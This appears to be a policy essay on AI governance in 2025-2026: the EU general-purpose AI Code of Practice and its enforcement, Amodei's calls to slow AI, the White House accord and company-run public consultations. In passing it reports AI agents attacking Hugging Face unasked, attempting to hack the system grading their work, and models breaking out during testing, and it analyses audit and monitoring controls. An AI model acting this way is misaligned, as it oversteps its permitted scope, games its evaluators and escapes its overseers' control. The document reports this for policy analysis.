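On copyright, Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft would make them prove their own compliance. The third draft relaxed several requirements. The final version dropped the duty to check other people's datasets but made the rule on infringing output firmer again, so authors and publishers may have regained some protection. Nobody outside the drafting can say whose comments led to these changes, because the chairs wrote the final version in private.

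The reason for dropping the performance indicators is harder to establish. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with sharper reporting duties. The change suited the companies, and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had called the second draft "overly prescriptive". But the indicators might also have been a bad idea in a field that changes this quickly.

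Dependence on the companies' technical knowledge is a poor explanation for the changes to discrimination and copyright, since lawyers and legislators understand both subjects. Campaigners were bound to notice those subjects first, but one participant who worked on AI governance and compared several topics said the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Companies evidently pushed hardest against the rules that would cost them most. The requirement for external evaluation survived, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

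On the test of terms, the code does better than a private agreement announced in public, because anyone could read and object to three drafts before the final one. But there is no public record of the meetings that mattered most to the companies, or of the last three months of drafting. The process does worse on the test of criticism. Most of the changes that campaigners resisted stayed in the text, while several of the companies' requests appeared in the next draft. Habermas's description fits in part, because officials publicised the openness of the process even though some participants had a much better chance of being heard. It does not fit completely, because the companies did not get everything they wanted and one of the largest rejected the final code.

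### Who signed

Companies had some bargaining power because they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without signatures the code would be "a massive waste of resources", so the drafters had to make enough concessions to get companies to sign. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that a day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text.

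Meta refused to sign the code about a week after it was published. It had objected since early 2025 that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

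Meta's refusal to sign the code gave it less freedom than it would have had under a purely voluntary scheme. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters another way. The code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it, so it matters more who had a say in its terms. Signatories also continue to meet with officials in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Civil society groups sit with businesses on an Advisory Forum for the whole Act, which held its second meeting in November 2026.

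### Enforcement in 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That is a much greater threat to a large developer than California's $1 million per violation. However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

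The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Readers of system cards cannot find these things out. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can be fined.

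OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's security incidents then became the first hard cases. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack from a company blog post. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

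By October the AI Office had judged the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This counts against the idea that officials stop asking questions once companies publish safety material. In November the Commission followed up with questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

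Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Because both companies' models broke out during testing, the Commission would have to address an exemption for research. Officials might argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

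In November, an open letter to EU leaders, signed by Stuart Russell among others, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their own models, including computing power and test results. The most demanding duties depend on these declarations. Alder's replies to the AI Office could be complete but misleading, and 36 people would have to check for this at every developer on the European market.

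## The September 2026 calls to slow AI and the White House accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Instead, President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in September 2026 asked leading developers for public promises. Trump treated the 2026 promises as proof that the industry could govern itself, which comes close to Habermas's description of refeudalisation. That description fits the weeks before the signing less well, because some signatories had been asking for binding rules.

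### The commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share what they learned about risks, guard their model weights and reward people who report security flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research societal risks such as discrimination, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

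The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released by any company, including GPT-4, so a developer slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without having to test them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 items in the White House's own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three items: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave one point for each item where they found enough evidence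 that the company had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

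A company can score low without having broken its promise. One that guards its weights well but tells nobody scores zero, and it may have security reasons for saying little. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Several signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment on weights hardly suited them. A high score may reflect what a company was doing before it made the commitments. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it signed.

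Wang and colleagues conclude that the promises were badly designed, because nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, listing what they have done about each part. This would take little effort, and it would have made most of the researchers' investigation unnecessary.

### Amodei's call to slow down

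The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made voluntary restraint an urgent subject again. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were the attack and the much faster progress of AI since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. The agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

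The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He mentioned Anthropic's own incidents and said every leading company should behave as if the attack had happened to it.

He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
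- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed immediately to the evaluators. They can tell outsiders whether a company is slowing down, but they cannot make it slow down. Amodei left the steps that would do that to agreements with others, which fits the reasons Anthropic gave for withdrawing its pause pledge in February. It also means that Anthropic's promise did little to slow it down.

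Amodei added that slowing down would allow time for the necessary public deliberations, because society "must have a say in how this technology is used". When a chief executive gives that reason, it invites the question of how much deliberation followed.

The first objections concerned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down, the leader tends to stay ahead. Karpf asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

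The blogger Rod Trent was less charitable. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" in the essay's title "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". He found the timing suspicious because days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the people building AI systems believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who led alignment research publicly agreed with Coxon. Trent regarded all this as the company's usual marketing.

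Marketing does not easily explain a resignation, and much of Amodei's case rested on an attack that METR had investigated and anyone could read about. But the objection about interest applies even if the warnings were sincere. In a second essay in November, Amodei wrote that his strategy of pulling competitors towards better practices works best for a company in the lead. Anthropic does fairly well on the test of visible interest, since its lead and its planned share sale were well known and Amodei stated the connection.

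### Rival plans

Anthropic was one of several companies with a plan. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises brokers under government oversight. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that other ideas quickly followed Amodei's essay. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

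*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' published positions. The table gives the parts most relevant to who would decide whether a model is safe.

| Company | Before a release | Outside checks | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block a dangerous one | Assessors chosen partly by random assignment | Federal law may override state law only if it is at least as strict |
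| OpenAI | An existing federal centre does the testing; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits | State laws serve as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | The company certifies its own model to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether the company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding state law |
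| Meta | No review; companies share partly trained models and staff with the government during training | Not mentioned | Cooperation between the companies and the federal government |

Under Anthropic's plan an official could refuse a release, whereas under Google's the company would vouch for itself and the auditor would begin by checking whether it had done what it said it would do. California's law similarly lets a developer choose its own standards. Meta warned that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for a regulator that would license models before deployment.

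Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and in the week when Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Two members of the House were circulating a draft bill at the same time. OpenAI called its idea "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. It had lobbied against the Californian statute a year earlier. Officials looking for a policy are likely to start from a complete one that is already available, and few campaign groups can write one that fast. But the blueprint was public, so anyone could criticise it.

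Smaller competitors objected that the largest companies were defining the rules, and Pielemeier and colleagues cite the Canadian developer Cohere as an example. They see many urgent calls for regulation but no clear rules, and want governance that includes more people and clearly assigns liability. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that the companies' decisions must serve the public interest.

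Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group for digital rights, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without measures such as agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks and an obligation to fix what the testers find. Otherwise, she warned, evaluation becomes a "checkbox exercise". The Belfer Center's researchers later found the same weakness. They could trace no documented response to most of the serious findings that outside evaluators had published.

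### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Agreements among rivals to hold back their products are suspect under competition law, even when made for good reasons, because customers lose the benefits of competition.

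Amodei had anticipated part of the difficulty, writing that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

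In public, Amodei made a proposal, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with it within hours. This might be evidence of an agreement, or they might only have been replying to an essay. The private talks about a standards body could matter more. If the case goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain documents, outsiders may learn more about those talks than any company has published.

The suit is a problem for anyone who, like Habermas, wants powerful organisations to argue openly. An executive who risks liability for saying publicly that the industry should slow down has a reason to keep quiet, or to say it only with a government's approval. The White House soon hosted the companies.

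### The accord of 29 September

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists those who signed alongside the president: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. Altman was giving the main speech at an OpenAI event in California that day.

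Press reports use two names for the document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the name and asked Congress to write it, but not the safety measures, into law.

The text takes up one page, with another for signatures. The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls:

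1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that faults are repaired;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

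They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them regardless.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Subjects | Safety and security, but also bias, privacy, children and the labelling of AI content | Capabilities, alignment, and cyber, biological and chemical risks |
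| Outside check | Outsiders attack the models and report flaws | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for failure | None | None |

The accord goes further than the older commitments on outside checking, since an auditor examines the company's controls as well as the model, but it is weaker on publicity. A board can act on an unfavourable audit, but none of the four layers obliges the company to show the audit to anyone else. California's law limits the loss because it still requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and reports, though not audits.

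Trump gave the executives lunch and signed the accord with them in a public ceremony. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the document to a constitution, found "a lot of commonality" among the leaders and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Huang, sitting beside him, said that safety was how companies earned trust. Zuckerberg told reporters afterwards that the idea was to give Americans and the companies' customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

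If the companies wanted only the public's confidence, Zuckerberg's explanation comes close to defining staged publicity. But he also called the accord a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei called it "a start" too. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as finished, declaring that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

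These remarks meet the minimum condition for applying Habermas's label, since people in power treated the accord as reason enough not to ask for more. The acclamation is harder to find, because most Americans kept telling pollsters they wanted mandatory standards. The people who cheered were investors and company founders in San Francisco, whom KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) shows celebrating the hands-off approach at a technology festival in October.

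### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no inspector, penalty or legal duty. Asked about oversight, he said it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they were so complex (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This is the argument that overseers must depend on the companies' expertise, and it is weak here because the federal government already has a centre that tests AI models, and METR had just investigated the most alarming incident of the year from outside.

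He promised that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who used AI for harm. Duball observes that the promise left out the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a signatory that advertised audits that never took place.

On the day of the ceremony, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside staff warnings about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the accord's four layers consist of employees monitoring their own company's work, and such internal controls may not be enough. OpenAI evidently had employees who saw the danger, but nobody who could make the executives listen. The board committee is meant to fill that gap, and it might do so if the warnings reach it unedited.

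Courts offer a slower kind of enforcement outside the accord. Another group of plaintiffs is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer fraud law. They argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

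### What was public, and who was in the room

Most of the accord's ideas had been public for weeks. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators, Google had proposed audits, and OpenAI had backed a bill on the subject. This counts against refeudalisation, because the accord followed competing public proposals, and it is not feudal for a company to get its way through open argument.

Trump published the accord with the signatures already attached, and neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions an earlier draft, a hearing or an invitation to comment. It does not settle any of the questions the companies had publicly disagreed on, such as whether an official could block a release. Amodei had proposed evaluators with continuous access to a company's training, but the accord mentions only an "auditor or evaluator" and does not define their access. Outsiders can see that his proposal was scaled back, but not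 who wanted that or what the companies or the president gave up.

The same government had already reached an arrangement with AI companies in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed on a voluntary framework, which the government did not publish. Smaller developers were unhappy about it. The August framework meets only half of Habermas's definition because it involved no show of openness. The September accord is better in that people can read it, but they have no way to know whether it rests on anything agreed in August.

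The caption of a photograph in the KQED article names Trump, Huang, Musk, Brockman, Sacks, House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the heads of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The caption may not name everyone present, but it includes nobody from an evaluator such as METR, a university, a union or a state government, although California and New York had already legislated on much the same subjects. The people who would have to carry out the audits do not seem to have helped describe them.

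Microsoft's head attended, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, though both companies had made the 2023 commitments. Malhotra and colleagues found that a partial programme does less than a full one to weaken demand for a law, and a pact that omits two of the largest technology companies is partial.

### The defence of a quick promise

The best argument for the accord is that Congress would not have acted sooner. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was elusive. California took 15 months from the veto of SB 1047 to have a law in force. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and secured promises from companies that had disagreed sharply. Meta agreed to an external audit, though its published plan does not mention them.

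Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing the most advanced AI remain unanswered. People who distrust regulators can reasonably prefer a voluntary standard, because companies can revise it within weeks, whereas a statute with a mistaken threshold may stay in force for years. Zuckerberg's point that the whole industry could agree to the accord also has some weight, since a stricter text might have had only two signatures.

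The defence is weakest where it cites the deadlock, which the government was helping to maintain. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation "which President Trump continues to oppose". A president willing to sign a bill could have pressed his party in Congress to write one. The pact was also quick to agree partly because it left out who would audit the companies, what access the auditors would have, and what would happen if they were dissatisfied.

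### Auditors and deadlines

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected in November that the accord does not specify who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Suppose Alder, the fictional company, hires the firm that helped design its monitoring system to check only whether the system is running. The firm reports that it is. Alder's board reads a favourable report, and Alder tells its customers it has passed an independent audit. Nobody has asked whether the system would notice a dangerous model. Under the accord's wording, Alder could argue that it had done what it promised.

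Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use stated criteria, explain their methods and submit their own work to outside review. They should also say what they left out, because readers may take a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai discloses that her firm sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it customers. Her argument still holds, because accountants and security assessors came to work under such rules for good reasons. An evaluator whom a company can dismiss faces the same temptation to be lenient that critics saw in METR's position, even if METR has so far resisted it.

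The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the president's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Semafor reported the outcome, and the White House published it on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Still undecided |
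|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether it can overrule managers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How detailed the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
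| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | What happens if they do not meet |

The deadlines are an improvement on 2023, when no one followed up. By the new year, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and it will be easy to report if a company has failed to hire one. But the promises remain voluntary, and a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and hear nothing from it for a year without missing a deadline.

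They also provide a modest test of whether criticism changes the outcome. Desai's objection appeared four weeks before the meeting, in a business magazine that executives read. The companies and the task force settled the timetable but did not change the definition of independence.

### Companies that wanted a law

Habermas describes organisations that bargain with the state to keep matters out of public hands, but in the autumn of 2026 one party to the accord kept trying to put the matter into public hands. In November, after signing the accord, Amodei called for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators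 by then. He wrote that the accord had advocated similar steps for the industry, which is a generous description of it.

A sceptic can answer that when the government is certain to refuse strict rules, companies can get credit for requesting them without bearing the burden. The suspicion is fair, and what the companies spend is better evidence than what they publish. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action suggests that its requests are sincere. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because it endorsed a bill on outside evaluators while its president was helping to pay for a campaign against stricter state laws. Meta said publicly that it did not want review before release, a position easy to reconcile with the accord.

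Regulatory capture doesn't explain the episode well either. In Stigler's account, industries sought regulation and got it on their own terms. Here the government refused regulation that part of the industry had requested, and Trump's side regarded the company that pushed hardest for it as a political opponent. The theory that companies regulate themselves to pre-empt a law fits Meta's conduct better than Anthropic's. It also requires a credible threat of a law, and the president had removed most of that threat before anyone signed the accord.

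In this case the state did most of the staging. The White House chose the name, arranged the ceremony, published the text and announced the deadlines. That matches what Habermas called the more exact sense of refeudalisation, in which the state takes up the methods of public relations. The arrangement had a drawback for Anthropic, because an official who wants to turn down the company's bill can point out that its chief executive has already signed the alternative.

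## Public consultations run by AI companies and by independent bodies

The public first saw the White House accord after it had been signed. On smaller questions, AI companies have sometimes asked members of the public for their views before deciding, and governments and universities have convened panels of citizens to discuss AI. These consultations could provide the discussion before a decision that refeudalisation lacks, or they could be a more elaborate display of openness. That depends on who sets the question, who takes part, what information they get, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

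The main company projects began in 2023, when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one within a few months. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) records that Google has commissioned one too. Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, described the companies as "getting ahead of the curve" while calls grew for a public say in AI regulation. The timing fits an attempt to pre-empt a law, but ChatGPT had also just brought AI to a mass audience, which was a good reason to ask people what they wanted.

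### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. During training, a model picks the answers that best fit a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the training then favours those answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, experimented with principles supplied by the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

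The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered out of scope, which left 275 statements. They discarded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that a chatbot could not do that. Today's models can send emails, so the proposal would now be a serious question.

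The researchers chose among the 275 statements by sorting participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. If 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.76 and the statement is included. If 95 per cent and 50 per cent agree, the score is 0.48 and the statement is excluded, even if the first group is much larger. The method protects minorities, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree, which most need discussion.

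The public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of them described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two were about equally good at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

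In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. She argues that the 2023 experiment proved the method works and that Anthropic lacks the will to use it.

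Anthropic now relies on interviews instead. *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents conversations that an AI interviewer held in December 2025 with Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic says that such interviews "help shape how we build Claude". They probably do, but the interviewer asked the company's own customers about their hopes and fears and did not ask them to make a decision.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

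In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey about the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave their reasons. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

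The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preferences. Researchers and models turned participants' disagreements with the Spec into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the amendments reflected what they had meant.

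OpenAI admitted all of this, and that a process with so many automated parts might not offer enough legitimacy. It also published the data so outsiders can look for patterns it missed. In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI listed collective alignment among the mechanisms that "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, though the company was free to set aside the survey's results.

### Meta's forums

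Meta has consulted the public more regularly than its rivals. It works with the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, whose director, James Fishkin, developed the deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample before and after the participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts.

After a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation, Meta held a forum on bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers the October 2023 forum, where 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents.

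In another Meta consultation, in November 2025, 550 people in India and the United States discussed AI wearables such as smart glasses, including who should make the rules for them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared their answers with those of a control group and measured what they had learned. In the same month the lab ran an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with 503 people from the same two countries.

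The Industry-Wide Forum gave participants better information than most consultations do. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance. Participants accepted AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to those uses if users had to approve an action before the agent took it. The lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

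It is much harder to find out what the companies did with these views. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings and calls the event a blueprint for further discussion, but names no product or policy that would change. On its general page about the forums, Meta gives one concrete result, a tool for muting speech in virtual worlds, from the 2022 forum. It promises updates on others and says the forums "inform" its decisions.

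Meta also chooses the topics. It looks for questions that are difficult, important and broader than a single product. These criteria make sense for a good discussion, but they exclude the question of whether to release a particular model. The Stanford lab seems comfortable with the companies' agenda. In July 2026 it held an invitation-only symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, on trust in AI and the obstacles people face in adopting it. That framing leaves little room for people who would rather not adopt it.

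### Panels that governments and universities convene

Governments can also set the questions for the panels they convene, as Belgium did in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty Belgians met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The foreign ministry asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities are, and what European politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years.

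Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three sessions and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The organisers chose not to begin with a briefing on what AI is. They gave participants a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and a book by Microsoft's president. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When participants turned out to be more critical of AI than expected, the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion.

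The panel agreed on nine key messages that repeatedly mentioned risks, but its recommendations favoured European leadership in AI, private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. Officials promised to pass the messages on to politicians. The panel could not have affected the AI Act, since negotiators had settled it two months before the first session.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", meaning that its organisers used citizens' participation to make an existing policy look legitimate. The change of experts is their best evidence. The content of the messages is weaker evidence, because sixty Belgians may simply want investment and jobs, and the researchers could follow only the French-speaking working groups. They conclude the same about a 2023 European Commission panel, which asked 150 citizens how to develop "desirable and fair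 virtual worlds". Only one of its 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies.

In October 2025 the Stanford lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's act on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The act gave participants something definite to argue about, and the lab again used control groups. But because the lab convened the poll, Colorado's legislators were not obliged to respond to the participants.

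The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which ask people around the world about AI, have more official users. The project's *Democracy and AI* lists Taiwan's digital ministry, the British and American AI safety institutes, Meta and Cohere among them. The project planned to make the dialogues permanent in 2026. It chooses its questions independently of the companies, but it also worked on Anthropic's experiment and advised the Industry-Wide Forum.

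| Consultation | Who set the question | Who took part | What they had to go on | What the organiser did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its non-profit partner | 1,002 Americans | Instructions and example statements | Trained an experimental model |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | The foreign ministry | 60 Belgians | Demonstrations and talks, with no initial briefing | Promised to pass it to politicians |
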